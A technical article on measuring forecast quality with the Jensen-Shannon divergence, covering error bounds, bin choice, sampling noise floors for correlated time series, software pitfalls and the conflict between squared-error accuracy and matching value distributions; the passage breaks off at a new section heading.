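Total variation determines the error rate of the best guess. The observer's best strategy is to name the series that has the larger share of its values in the observed value's bin. This guess is wrong with probability ½ Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), which equals ½ − V/4. This probability is 40 per cent for all three pairs, although the largest JSD is seven times the smallest. The JSD also depends on how certain the observer can be about each value. In the first pair, every guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right. In the third, the observer can identify the source of a fifth of the values with certainty, and the rest give no information about their source.

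The JSD alone is enough to bound the error rate of the best guess. The upper bound on the JSD implies that the best guess is wrong at most (1 − d)/2 of the time, where d is the JSD in bits. The lower bound, V²/8, implies that it is wrong at least ½ − √(JSD/2) of the time, with the JSD in nats. For the roll forecast, the error rate is therefore between 31 and 45 per cent. The V²/8 bound is loose at large differences, since it gives only 0.5 when V is 2 and the JSD is 0.693. Sason gives the tightest possible lower bound for a given V, which is ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ − V/4. This bound is also 0.020 for the three pairs above, but it reaches 0.693 when V is 2.

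With many values, even distributions with a low JSD become easy to tell apart. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, considered an observer who receives N independent values, all from the same series, and weighs the evidence from each in the best possible way. They proved that the error rate is at most e when

N ≥ ln(1/e) / JSD

with the JSD in nats. For the roll forecast, 41 values are enough for an error rate of 5 per cent. This is a guarantee and can be generous. Here 11 values would do, because a single roll in an outer bin proves that the values are measured, and a measured sample of 11 contains no such roll only 9 per cent of the time. At a JSD of 0.001, the guarantee requires about 3,000 values.

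If the observer instead guesses separately from each value and takes a majority vote, the number of values that Richter and colleagues can guarantee to be enough grows with the inverse square of the JSD. For the roll forecast, this number is more than 500. Each guess has equal weight, so a conclusive value counts no more than a doubtful one. Neither figure applies directly to consecutive values of a time series, because they are usually not independent.

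### Forecasts that do not overlap the measurements

The JSD reaches its maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, so it cannot show how far apart they are. Suppose that measured water temperatures lie between 10 and 14 degrees. A forecast with the right pattern but a bias of 5 degrees gives values between 15 and 19, and one with a bias of 50 degrees gives values between 60 and 64. With one-degree bins, neither forecast has values in the same bin as the measurements, so both have a JSD of ln 2. The formula compares the proportion of values in each bin and ignores the distance between bins. Total variation has the same limitation. As Okamura points out, it stays at 2 for any two distributions that do not overlap.

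A small error can also produce the maximum score. If the measured water level in a reservoir stays at 2.04 metres and the predicted level stays at 2.06, a bin edge at 2.05 puts them in separate bins, so the JSD is ln 2 even though the error is only two centimetres.

The Wasserstein distance has no such maximum. For a single variable, it is the average distance the predicted values would have to move to reproduce the measured distribution. It is 5 degrees for the first temperature forecast, 50 degrees for the second, and 2 centimetres for the reservoir. The University of Reading's *New paper evaluating the performance of climate models based on Wasserstein distance* describes a method that ranks climate models by this distance.

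A Wasserstein distance in degrees cannot be averaged with one in metres unless the analyst first rescales both, and a few absurd values can dominate the result. If an instrument fault puts one reading of 10,000 into a year of hourly wind speeds, that reading alone adds more than 1 metre per second to the Wasserstein distance but at most 0.00004 to the JSD.

For forecasts that are already roughly right, the benefit of a fixed scale probably outweighs the drawback of a flat maximum. The JSD between two normal distributions is still below its maximum at a bias of four standard deviations, and an analyst could detect such a bias from the means alone. The flat maximum is a more serious problem when an analyst calibrates a poor model by minimising the JSD, because cutting the bias from 50 degrees to 5 would not improve the score.

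## From two series to two histograms, and how much of the score is noise

Computing the JSD from histograms requires choosing bins, and this choice can change the score more than a real improvement in the forecast would. Even a forecast with exactly the right distribution scores above zero when the series are short.

### Counting both series in the same bins

The two series should cover the same period. Measurements from a single winter would differ from a forecast for the whole year even if the forecast were perfect. If the instrument failed for a week, the analyst drops that week from the prediction too. The values should also be averages over the same length of time, because hourly mean wind speeds vary less than ten-minute means from the same mast.

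Next, the analyst chooses one set of bin edges for both series, wide enough to contain every value of either. Setting the edges separately, from each series' own minimum to its own maximum, can hide a large error. If every predicted value were twice the measured one, the predicted bins would also be twice as wide and the two histograms would be identical. If the edges cover only the measured range and the program discards values outside them, the comparison omits the forecast's most extreme errors. Open-ended outer bins prevent this. An analyst who ranks several forecasts needs the same edges for all of them.

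The analyst then converts the counts to shares and puts them into the JSD formula. MedPy, a Python library for medical images, has a JSD function that requires the same bins for both histograms. Its documentation says the result ranges from 0 to 1 for normalised histograms and from 0 to infinity for raw counts.

infomeasure's *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a page from the documentation of a Python package for information theory, has an example small enough to check by hand. It consists of two lists of 20 whole numbers between 1 and 9. In the table below, the first list plays the part of the measurements, the second plays the part of the forecast, and each number has its own bin.

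| Number | Measured count | Predicted count | Added to the JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.0173 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.0364 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.0364 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.0173 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 0.1201 |

The package returns the same total, 0.120. More than half of it comes from the numbers 6 and 7, which the two lists contain in opposite proportions. This breakdown helps locate a fault, but it depends on where the bin edges lie. Osaki makes a similar point about the KL divergence, advising readers to treat each category's contribution as diagnostic when the categories come mainly from discretisation.

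### Why wider bins lower the score

Merging two bins can lower the JSD or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Grouping the nine values in the example into three bins (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) lowers the score from 0.120 to 0.066. Merging the last two bins then lowers it to 0, because each list has ten numbers from 1 to 3 and ten from 4 to 9.

The JSD is the average information that one value gives about which series it came from. An observer who learns only that a number lies between 4 and 9 cannot know more about its source than one who learns the number itself. The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Each bin adds its mixture share M times g(ε) to the JSD, where g is a convex curve and ε is the relative difference (P − Q)/(P + Q), now with its sign. When two bins merge, their mixture shares add up, and the new ε is the average of the old ones, weighted by those shares. On a convex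 curve, the height at an average is at most the average of the heights, so

(M₁ + M₂) g(ε) ≤ M₁ g(ε₁) + M₂ g(ε₂)

The two sides are equal only if ε₁ = ε₂, which means the ratio of P to Q is the same in both bins. Splitting a bin reverses the step, so it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. With a single bin for all values, the score is 0. If the bins are so narrow that no measured value shares a bin with a predicted value, the score is ln 2, even if both series follow the same distribution.

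Scores from different binnings are therefore not comparable. A JSD of 0.02 from 10 bins may describe a worse forecast than a JSD of 0.04 from 100 bins. A reader can't convert one score into the other, because the effect of splitting a bin depends on how the values are distributed within it. The inequality also applies only when one set of bins subdivides the other, so twelve bins can give a lower score than ten if their edges lie in different places.

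A few bins are enough to capture most of a smooth difference between two distributions. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the exact JSD is 0.111. Two bins that meet halfway between the means give 0.075. Six bins, with the inner four one standard deviation wide and the outer two open-ended, give 0.104, so splitting them further could add only about 0.007.

### Smooth curves and cumulative shares

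Kernel density estimation replaces the histogram with a smooth curve, made by placing a small hump, called a kernel, at every value and adding up the humps. The curve has no bin edges, so two reservoir levels no longer count as completely different just because an edge falls between them. But the analyst has to choose the width of the humps, called the bandwidth, which affects the score much as bin width does. For the two lists of 20 numbers, infomeasure returns 0.0129 with a box-shaped kernel of bandwidth 3 and 0.00074 with a bell-shaped one of bandwidth 2. The score from plain counts is about 160 times the bell-shaped kernel's score. On a scale from 1 to 9, humps that wide smooth out nearly all the difference between the lists.

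Nguyen and Vreeken (2015), in *Non-parametric Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, object that an analyst who picks a kernel may end up studying the assumptions behind it instead of the data. They replace the densities with cumulative shares. Let F(x) be the share of measured values that are at most x, and G(x) the same for the predicted values. The symmetric version of their score is

∫ [ F log₂( 2F/(F + G) ) + G log₂( 2G/(F + G) ) ] dx

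A program can compute F and G directly from the sorted values, so a single variable needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. For the reservoir levels of 2.04 and 2.06 metres, F and G differ only between those two levels, so the score is 0.02 rather than the maximum.

The cumulative version is an integral over x, so it carries the units of x and its upper limit depends on the range of the data. Scores for roll and heave are therefore no longer on one scale. It also gives more weight to a given gap between F and G at the low end, where both are small, so an analyst interested in storms would have to reverse the sign of the wind speeds first. In tests on artificial data, Nguyen and Vreeken's measure was the best overall at detecting differences between distributions. The four measures it was compared with did not include a JSD computed from histograms, so the tests do not show how much an analyst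 with a single variable would gain by switching.

### When a program treats the series as probabilities

The SciPy function `jensenshannon` takes two lists of probabilities and normalises any list that does not add up to 1. This is convenient for bin counts, but it also means that the function returns a plausible number when given two raw series.

The series (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) contain the same values, so their value distributions are identical and the JSD should be 0. SciPy divides each series by its sum, 6, and compares (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) with (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The divergence between these is 0.087, and the function returns its square root, 0.295. The opposite error occurs when the measured series is (1, 2, 3) and the predicted series is (2, 4, 6). Every predicted value is twice the measured one, but dividing each series by its sum makes them equal, so the result is 0.

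With raw series, each time step acts as a category, and its "probability" is its fraction of the series total. The result therefore depends on timing. If the two series have the same total and vary only modestly around their mean, the one-eighth formula for small differences gives

result ≈ ⅛ (RMSE / mean)²

For (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), the mean squared error is 8/3 and the mean is 2, which gives 0.083, close to the exact value of 0.087. A study that reported this number beside the RMSE would be reporting pointwise error twice. The calculation is legitimate when the time steps are the categories, for example when comparing how a year's rain divides among the months, but it then compares timing, not how often each amount of rain falls.

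PerMetrics, a Python library of error measures for forecasts, does not make histograms either. The source code of permetrics (2020) puts the values of the two series directly into the JSD formula with base-2 logarithms, without dividing them by their sums. The formula gives 0.755 for (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and 0.735 for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6). Converting the data from metres to centimetres multiplies the result by 100, although the library lists the measure's range as 0 to 1.

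A zero in either series causes a further error. The code multiplies 0 by the logarithm of 0, which is undefined, and by default replaces the result with 1. A perfect forecast of a wind record that contains one hour of zero wind would therefore score 1, the worst value in the listed range. An earlier version of *JSD*, permetrics' page on the function, used the measured values 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the predicted values 2.5, 0, 2 and 8 as its example. The current code gives this fairly close forecast a score of 1 because of the zero.

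In the newer permetrics documentation, *JSD* uses probabilities in its example and warns that ordinary forecast values can give meaningless results unless they are normalised. Normalising them would not solve the problem, because it only reproduces what SciPy does. TorchMetrics also lists the JSD among its regression measures, which are for numerical predictions, but its *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* specifies that the inputs are distributions. An analyst can check whether a program counts values first by giving it (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), since it will return 0 if it does.

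### The score of two samples from one distribution

Even if a forecast has exactly the right value distribution, its histogram will differ by chance from the measured one when the two come from separate random samples. Each bin adds zero or a positive amount to the JSD, so these differences accumulate instead of cancelling out. The sampling floor is the JSD expected from these chance differences alone.

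The floor follows from the one-eighth formula. Let n be the number of measured values and m the number of predicted ones, all independent, and let Pᵢ be the true probability of bin i for both. The observed share of bin i varies from sample to sample with variance Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)/n in the measured series and Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)/m in the predicted one. The expected square of the difference between the two shares is the sum of these variances. Dividing by Pᵢ, adding up the bins and multiplying by one eighth gives

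expected JSD ≈ ⅛ (1/n + 1/m) Σ (1 − Pᵢ) = (B − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is B − 1 whatever the shape of the distribution. The floor therefore depends only on the number of bins and the number of values in each series.

The same approximation shows how widely the score varies around the floor. The score is roughly (1/n + 1/m)/8 times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. The number is B − 1 because the share of the last bin follows from the others. The table gives the floor and the score that chance alone exceeds 5 per cent of the time.

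| Values in each series | Floor, 10 bins | 5% limit, 10 bins | Floor, 50 bins | 5% limit, 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | 0.0245 | 0.0332 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0042 | 0.0123 | 0.0166 |
| 8,760 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.0019 |

With 500 values in each series and 50 bins, a forecast whose distribution is exactly right scores almost 0.030, which is what a bias of half a standard deviation would score without noise. For the bias of one standard deviation discussed earlier, raising the number of bins from 6 to 50 would add about 0.007 of real divergence and 0.022 of noise. Lengthening only one series has a limited effect. If a model simulates a thousand years but the measurements cover only one, the term 1/m almost vanishes but 1/n remains, so the floor is still half of what it would be with two one-year series.

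The two lists of 20 numbers have nine bins, so their floor is 8/8 × (1/20 + 1/20) = 0.1. The approximation is rough with so few numbers per bin, but it suggests that the score of 0.120 is mostly noise.

Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, found approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of the JSD in uncorrelated random sequences. They used the JSD to divide DNA into stretches of uniform composition. Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, derived the chi-square law for two samples from the same distribution and showed that the score is approximately normal when the distributions differ.

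Noise also raises the score of a forecast that is wrong. If both series have n values and can have values in all B bins, Stewart's formulas give an upward bias between (B − 1)/(4n) and B/(4n) in large samples, however much the distributions differ. The lower figure is the sampling floor for two series of equal length. The bias is smaller when one series cannot have values in some of the bins. In the four-bin roll example, where the forecast has no values in the outer bins, the bias is about 0.28/n, compared with a floor of 0.75/n.

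### How many values and how many bins

*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) tests the chi-square law by simulation. The paper is about monitoring bank models that predict defaults, and it derives the law as a new result, although Stewart had reached it seven years earlier. For 10,000 pairs of samples drawn from a single distribution over 10 bins, the scores followed the predicted curve closely and averaged 0.0023. The stated sample size is 500, for which the paper's formula predicts an average of 0.0045, so the reported average fits samples of 1,000. Computing the floor from the formula is therefore safer than copying it from the paper's results.

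They also used the law to test for differences, reporting one whenever the JSD exceeded the law's 5 per cent limit. When both samples came from the same normal distribution, the test gave a false alarm in 3.4 to 4.7 per cent of trials, with sample sizes from 200 to 1,000. The highest false-alarm rate was 7.1 per cent for the same kind of test based on the KL divergence, and 6.4 per cent for one based on the population stability index, a banking measure identical to Jeffreys' divergence.

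The JSD test missed many real differences in small samples. When the bias was a quarter of a standard deviation, it detected the difference in 27 per cent of trials with 200 values in each sample, 55 per cent with 400 and 97 per cent with 1,000. The stability index detected slightly more at 200, 32 per cent, and about the same at 1,000. Karasan and Hekimoğlu concede that the JSD's low rate of false alarms may be partly due to the poor fit of the chi-square law in small samples rather than to a better test.

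The sizes of the signal and the noise explain these detection rates. A bias of a quarter of a standard deviation has a true JSD of about 0.008. With 200 values in each sample and 10 bins, the floor is 0.011 and the 5 per cent limit is 0.021, so a typical score of about 0.019 is below it. With 1,000 values in each sample, the limit is 0.004 and a typical score of 0.010 is well above it.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 values in each sample and an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, or 10 if the distribution is skewed, for the chi-square law to hold. They regard 10 to 20 bins as typical, suggest merging neighbouring bins that are too sparse, and advise reporting the score for several numbers of bins. Reporting several scores is easy and would help readers of forecast studies, because a difference between two forecasts that appears with 10, 20 and 40 bins is more credible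 than one that appears only with 40.

They prefer bins that each hold the same number of values to bins of equal width, but this choice suits forecasts less well. Such bins keep the counts high but put the whole upper tail into one bin. With ten of them, a ship model that never predicts a roll above the 95th percentile could score perfectly if a tenth of its values fall in the top bin. A designer who cares about large rolls needs separate bins in the upper tail, and must accept more noise or obtain a longer record.

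### Neighbouring values carry little new information

The formula for the floor holds for independent values, but the values in a time series are rarely independent. A ship's roll angle changes little in a tenth of a second, and strong wind in one hour usually continues into the next. Recording the roll ten times as often multiplies n by ten but gives almost no new information about how often the ship reaches each angle.

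Lesne, Blanc and Pezard (2009), in *Entropy estimation of very short symbolic sequences*, work out the consequences for series of up to 1,000 symbols. They define a correlation time τ as half the sum of the autocorrelations at all lags, positive and negative, including the value of 1 at lag 0. The variance of the observed share of a symbol is then 2τP(1 − P)/n instead of P(1 − P)/n. We can therefore estimate the share from the series no more precisely than from n/(2τ) independent values, and this number is the effective size of the series. In an uncorrelated series only lag 0 contributes, so τ is one half and the effective size is n. Lesne and colleagues warn that using n instead of the effective size drastically underestimates the errors.

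If the correlation is multiplied by 0.82 at each time step, then 2τ = (1 + 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 10, and a series of 500 values has an effective size of about 50. If both series are like this, the floor with 10 bins rises from 0.0045 to 0.045 and the 5 per cent limit rises to 0.085. A score of 0.04 would look like clear evidence of a fault if all 500 values were treated as independent, but here it is typical of a forecast with the right distribution.

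The effective size is only an estimate. The formula uses the autocorrelations of a yes-or-no series that records whether each value lies in a given bin, so every bin has its own τ. For example, a storm may keep the wind in the top bins for a day, while moderate speeds last only hours. When τ differs between bins, the noise is larger in some than in others, so the chi-square law no longer holds exactly. In a regular oscillation such as a ship's roll, positive and negative autocorrelations partly cancel, so the effective size can be larger than the slow change from one reading to the next suggests.

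A good forecast can also score below the floor, because the formula assumes that the predicted series is independent of the measured one. If the measured month had three storms instead of the usual two, a forecast that follows the weather has three as well, and both histograms have the same surplus of high winds. The variance of the difference between the shares is then lower by twice their covariance, so the floor is too high for such a forecast. A perfect forecast of every value has a JSD of exactly 0, however short the record is. The full floor applies to simulations that do not follow the actual sequence of events, such as climate models and ship simulations driven by random waves with the right statistics.

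### Subtracting the floor and resampling the series

The simplest correction subtracts the expected noise from the score. Berard, Rubenstein and Krogel (2026), in *Denoising Diffusion Monte Carlo Electron Densities with Physically Informed Variance Stabilization*, do this for simulations that locate electrons in a material by random sampling. Their histograms are three-dimensional, with 262,144 cells for diamond. They compared methods for removing noise by computing the JSD between each cleaned histogram and a reference made from more than 5 billion samples. As the number of input samples grew, the scores of the best methods stopped improving because the reference itself was noisy. After Berard and colleagues subtracted the reference's share of the noise floor, which is C/(8N ln 2) bits for C cells and N reference samples, the scores kept improving up to a billion input samples.

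Their formula uses the number of cells, whereas the chi-square law uses that number minus one. The difference is negligible with 262,144 cells, but with 10 bins it would make the floor 11 per cent too high. In a comparison of time series, the analyst would also have to use effective sample sizes, and a good forecast might get a negative score. A score slightly below zero means only that the noise is as large as the divergence.

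The jackknife estimates the bias from the data without using the formula for the floor. The analyst leaves out one value, recomputes the score, and repeats this for every value. Leaving out values makes the sample smaller and the bias slightly larger, and the size of the increase shows how much bias the full sample has. Let D be the original score, D₁ the average score after leaving out one measured value, and D₂ the average after leaving out one predicted value. A corrected score is

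D + (n − 1)(D − D₁) + (m − 1)(D − D₂)

If the bias is a/n + c/m, then D₁ has a bias of a/(n − 1) + c/m, so the second term equals −a/n and cancels the first part of the bias. The third term cancels c/m in the same way. Stewart proves that jackknifing reduces the bias from order 1/N to order 1/N², where N is the sample size. The calculation is fast because leaving out any value from the same bin gives the same result, so each series needs at most B recomputations.

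Like the simple formula for the floor, the jackknife assumes independent values, as Lesne and colleagues point out. Leaving out one roll angle changes little if the readings just before and after it are almost the same. Leaving out whole blocks of consecutive values fixes this, provided each block is much longer than the time over which the series stays correlated.

A permutation test estimates the noise in the score from the data instead of from the chi-square distribution. The analyst pools all the values, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the JSD and repeats this many times. If the two distributions are the same, the actual score should look like one of these random scores. For the two lists of 20 numbers, the average over all possible splits is 0.128. The actual score of 0.120 is below that average, so it is no evidence that the lists come from different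 distributions. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests when bins are too sparse for the chi-square distribution.

For time series, the analyst has to permute blocks of values, because shuffling single values would destroy the correlation between successive values and make the noise look too small. If the two series cover the same dates, it is better to cut both into matching blocks, such as weeks, and toss a coin for each block to decide whether to swap its measured and predicted values. Every reshuffled pair then covers the same seasons, and storms that appear in both original series still appear in both reshuffled ones.

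A block bootstrap can also show how precise a score is. The analyst repeatedly draws weeks at random with replacement, keeping each week's measured and predicted values together, and recomputes the JSD from the new pair of series. The spread of the results indicates how much the score would change with another stretch of weather. Their average tends to be higher than the original score, because redrawing adds sampling noise on top of that in the original data. To compare two forecasts, the analyst can score both on the same redrawn weeks and take the difference, which cancels much of the noise they share.

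The most direct baseline is the JSD between two measured periods, computed with the same bins and series length as the comparison with the forecast. If the wind speeds of two measured years have a JSD of 0.01, a climate simulation that scores 0.012 against one of them is almost as close to that year as the other measured year is. Without needing a noise model, this baseline accounts for the correlation between neighbouring hours and the real variation from year to year, both of which the sampling floor leaves out.

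The baseline JSD depends on which measured periods are compared. January and July differ because of the season, so their JSD would be too lenient a standard. Even and odd hours of the same year would be too strict, since each hour closely resembles the next. A single pair of years gives a noisy baseline, but ten measured years provide 45 pairs, which show how far apart two real years typically are. A forecast that follows the actual weather should score below this baseline because, unlike a different year, it covers the same storms as the measurements.

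## What the score cannot see: timing, order and the pull of squared error

The JSD depends only on how many values fall in each bin, so reordering the predicted values doesn't change it. An analyst could forecast this year's hourly wind speeds by shuffling last year's 8,760 measurements. The score would be the JSD between the two years, which is usually close to zero, even though the forecast contains no information about when the wind will blow.

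Other scores that compare value distributions are also insensitive to order. In *Expectations vs. Realities*, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) tested several scores on a simulated series and a shuffled copy. The Wasserstein distance between the pooled values stayed small, which they list as its main limitation.

A low JSD therefore does not show that a forecast is skilful. A skilful forecast can also have a high JSD, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error usually has the wrong value distribution.

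### Why the most accurate forecast varies too little

Suppose a storm front is equally likely to reach a wind farm tomorrow or miss it, and the wind will blow at 12 metres per second if it arrives and at 4 if it misses. A forecast of 12 has a squared error of 0 or 64, which averages 32. A forecast of 8 has a squared error of 16 in both cases. The best forecast by squared error is therefore 8, a speed that will not occur. If every day were like this, the forecast would be a flat line at 8, and its JSD from the measured speeds could reach the maximum.

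In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome over all occasions when the forecaster has the same information. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) states this as a theorem. Any other forecast has an expected squared error that is larger by the square of the forecast's distance from that mean.

The outcome is the conditional mean plus a remainder that the forecaster could not have predicted. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

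variance of the outcome = variance of the conditional mean + average remaining variance

The best forecast has only the first part of this variance. Unless the remainder is always zero, the forecast is under-dispersed: its values vary less than the measured ones. Green and colleagues conclude that no single-valued forecast can both minimise the expected squared error and match the distribution of the outcomes. This conflict comes from missing information, so a better model using the same information would not remove it.

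The JSD detects this fault only if the bins are fine enough. If there are only two bins, split at the mean, a symmetric forecast has half its values in each bin no matter how little it varies, so its JSD against symmetric measurements is 0.

Under-dispersion grows with the forecast horizon. Green and colleagues simulated the Mackey-Glass system, an irregular oscillation, with random disturbances, and ran 1,000 continuations from each starting point. The unpredictable share of the variance was 5 per cent at 20 steps ahead, 57 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 200. The best forecast at those horizons would therefore have about 97, 66 and 36 per cent of the outcome's standard deviation.

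Real forecasts show the same effect. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found that general-purpose forecasting models gave nearly flat predictions of the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. The effect largely disappeared when the models predicted the same stocks' trading volume, which is easier to predict. In the same study, models trained only to rank the stocks correctly gave predictions that varied more than 20 times as much as the actual returns, so a forecast can also get the distribution wrong by varying too much.

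### Five forecasts of the same outcome

Let the outcome have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a forecast have mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcome. Subich and colleagues give the expected squared error as

s² + 1 − 2sρ

The expected squared error is lowest at s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.8, the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.8 and an expected squared error of 0.64 + 1 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its RMSE is 0.60. Subich and colleagues observed this relation while training GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For temperature patterns about 400 kilometres across, the ratio of predicted to actual amplitude closely followed the correlation as training went on.

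The table compares this forecast with four others, assuming that all the varying quantities are normally distributed. The JSDs are for the exact distributions, so they have no sampling noise.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | RMSE | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Best forecast multiplied by 1.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Best forecast plus a new random error | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
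| Long-term mean at every step | 0 | 1.00 | up to 0.69 |
| Random draw from past values | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The RMSE ranks the best forecast first and the random draw last, whereas the JSD gives the random draw a perfect score and ranks the best forecast behind it. The best forecast exceeds two standard deviations in only 54 hours of a year, compared with 199 for the outcome, although its JSD of 0.012 may look negligible. A bias of about 0.3 standard deviations would produce the same JSD.

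Stretching the best forecast corrects these frequencies and raises the RMSE only slightly, but it makes the individual predictions too extreme. When the stretched forecast is 2, the outcome averages only 1.6. The RMSE rises more when the forecast is less skilful. At a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has an RMSE of 0.87 and a JSD of about 0.093. Stretching it to the right standard deviation raises the RMSE to 1.00, the same as for a constant forecast of the mean.

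The third forecast in the table adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same as that of the real error. Forecasting programs do something similar when they draw one possible future from a predicted distribution instead of reporting its mean. The resulting forecast varies realistically, but the added error is unrelated to the real one, so the expected squared error doubles.

### What each ranking is good for

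The RMSE ranking suits a grid operator scheduling power stations for tomorrow, whose costs grow roughly with the square of the error. The JSD ranking suits a planner estimating a wind farm's long-term yield, for whom the random draw is as good as the stretched forecast. Someone who needs both a realistic distribution of values and the right timing could use the RMSE to choose among forecasts with similar JSDs.

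Green and colleagues recommend first finding the model with the lowest squared error, then keeping every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of that minimum, and finally selecting the one whose value distribution is closest to the measured one. They suggest a tolerance near zero when even small errors matter, and a wider one for planning and stress tests.

The normal example shows why a small tolerance can help. Squared error changes slowly near its minimum, so stretching the best forecast from a standard deviation of 0.80 to 0.93 raises the error by only 5 per cent but reduces the JSD by about 90 per cent, from 0.012 to 0.0012.

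The gains on real data were smaller. Green and colleagues made 12,600 comparisons on nine datasets, including electricity demand, traffic and weather. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the median improvement in the Wasserstein distance was 17.3 per cent. They chose among models they had already trained and did not stretch any forecasts, which may explain part of why the gains were smaller.

NRMSE and JSD rank two of the ship forecasts by Palma and colleagues differently. Their Bayesian forecast averages 100 predictions made with different settings. Over one wave period, on data from the most detailed of three ship simulations, it had a lower average NRMSE than the best single setting (0.274 against 0.333) but a higher JSD (0.0250 against 0.0141). Palma and colleagues nevertheless describe the Bayesian forecast as consistently better on all their measures. Averaging could have raised the JSD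 by smoothing the forecast, but it lowered both scores on the other two simulations.

### Separate histograms for hours, seasons and lead times

An analyst can recover some of the lost timing by making a separate histogram for each hour of the day. If a forecast of electricity demand runs twelve hours late, its pooled histogram still matches the measured one, but its histogram for 3 a.m. contains the demand from 3 p.m. *Forging Time Series with Language* (2025) similarly judges artificial series with one histogram for each time step, but it averages absolute differences instead of JSDs.

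If both series have the same number of values in every hour, the average of the 24 separate JSDs is never lower than the pooled JSD. If we label each value by both its hour and its bin, the JSD over the resulting cells equals that average. Merging the hours gives the pooled histogram, and merging cells can't raise the JSD. Separate histograms can therefore reveal errors that cancel out in the pool.

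Finer histograms also contain more noise. The next table gives the number of cells and the sampling floor for a measured year and a predicted year of hourly values, sorted into ten bins. The floors assume independent observations, so they are only a rough guide.

| What the analyst counts | Cells | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|
| All values together | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Values by hour of day | 240 | 0.006 |
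| Values by month and hour | 2,880 | 0.075 |
| Step-to-step changes | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Pairs of neighbouring values | 100 | 0.003 |
| Triples of neighbouring values | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Three-value patterns | 6 | 0.0001 |
| Six-value patterns | 720 | 0.02 |

A separate histogram for each combination of month and hour contains only about 30 values from each series, which raises the floor above most of the scores an analyst would want to interpret. Dividing the data into four seasons and a few parts of the day may be a better compromise. Even histograms for each month and hour miss some errors. For example, swapping whole days within January puts storms on the wrong dates but leaves every January histogram unchanged.

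Separate histograms for each lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it refers to, show how quickly the forecast loses variation. Pooling all lead times could hide a nearly flat forecast for the third day behind good forecasts for the first.

### Changes and neighbouring values

A histogram of the step-to-step changes can detect a shuffled series. Suppose the values have standard deviation 1 and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.75. The changes then have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Shuffling removes the correlation and raises this variance to 2, so the standard deviation of the changes doubles. If the values are normal, the JSD of the changes is about 0.093, while the JSD of the values is still 0.

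*Schrödinger bridges with jumps for time series generation* (2026) compares both the values and the changes in real and artificial energy series, but reports quantiles instead of a divergence. An analyst needs both comparisons because comparing only the changes would miss a constant added to every value. A second histogram for the changes doubles the number of bins to fill.

A joint histogram counts combinations of neighbouring values. The repeating series 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the JSD between their value distributions is 0. Only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur in the first series, while all four possible pairs are equally common in the second. The JSD between the two sets of pairs is 0.216. Joint histograms can also show the levels at which large changes occur, for instance whether wind speed fluctuates more in strong wind. A histogram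 of changes alone does not record this.

Researchers who reconstruct the equations behind a series already use joint histograms, though generally with the KL divergence. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) turns recordings of a nerve cell's voltage into groups of three values spaced 13 time steps apart. This spacing lets each group cover more of a cycle without adding histogram bins.

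The number of cells grows quickly with each dimension. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses 30 bins per dimension, which gives 900 cells in two dimensions and 27,000 in three. With 27,000 cells and two years of hourly values, most cells would be empty or nearly so. The simple formula then gives a floor of about 0.77, which exceeds the JSD's maximum, so the formula no longer applies. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) avoids cells by using kernel density estimates instead of histograms.

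Another option is to compare power spectra, which show how much of a series' variance comes from each frequency. *Position* (2026), a paper on dynamical systems and time-series models, states that for a series with stable statistics the spectrum is equivalent to the autocorrelations. But a prediction can match the measured series in both spectrum and value distribution and still have the wrong timing. Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) note in *MarathonTS* that statisticians have methods for randomising the timing of a series' oscillations while preserving its spectrum and value distribution.

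A pointwise error is therefore still necessary when timing matters. *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a pointwise error, a divergence between binned distributions and a distance between spectra.

### Counting up-and-down patterns

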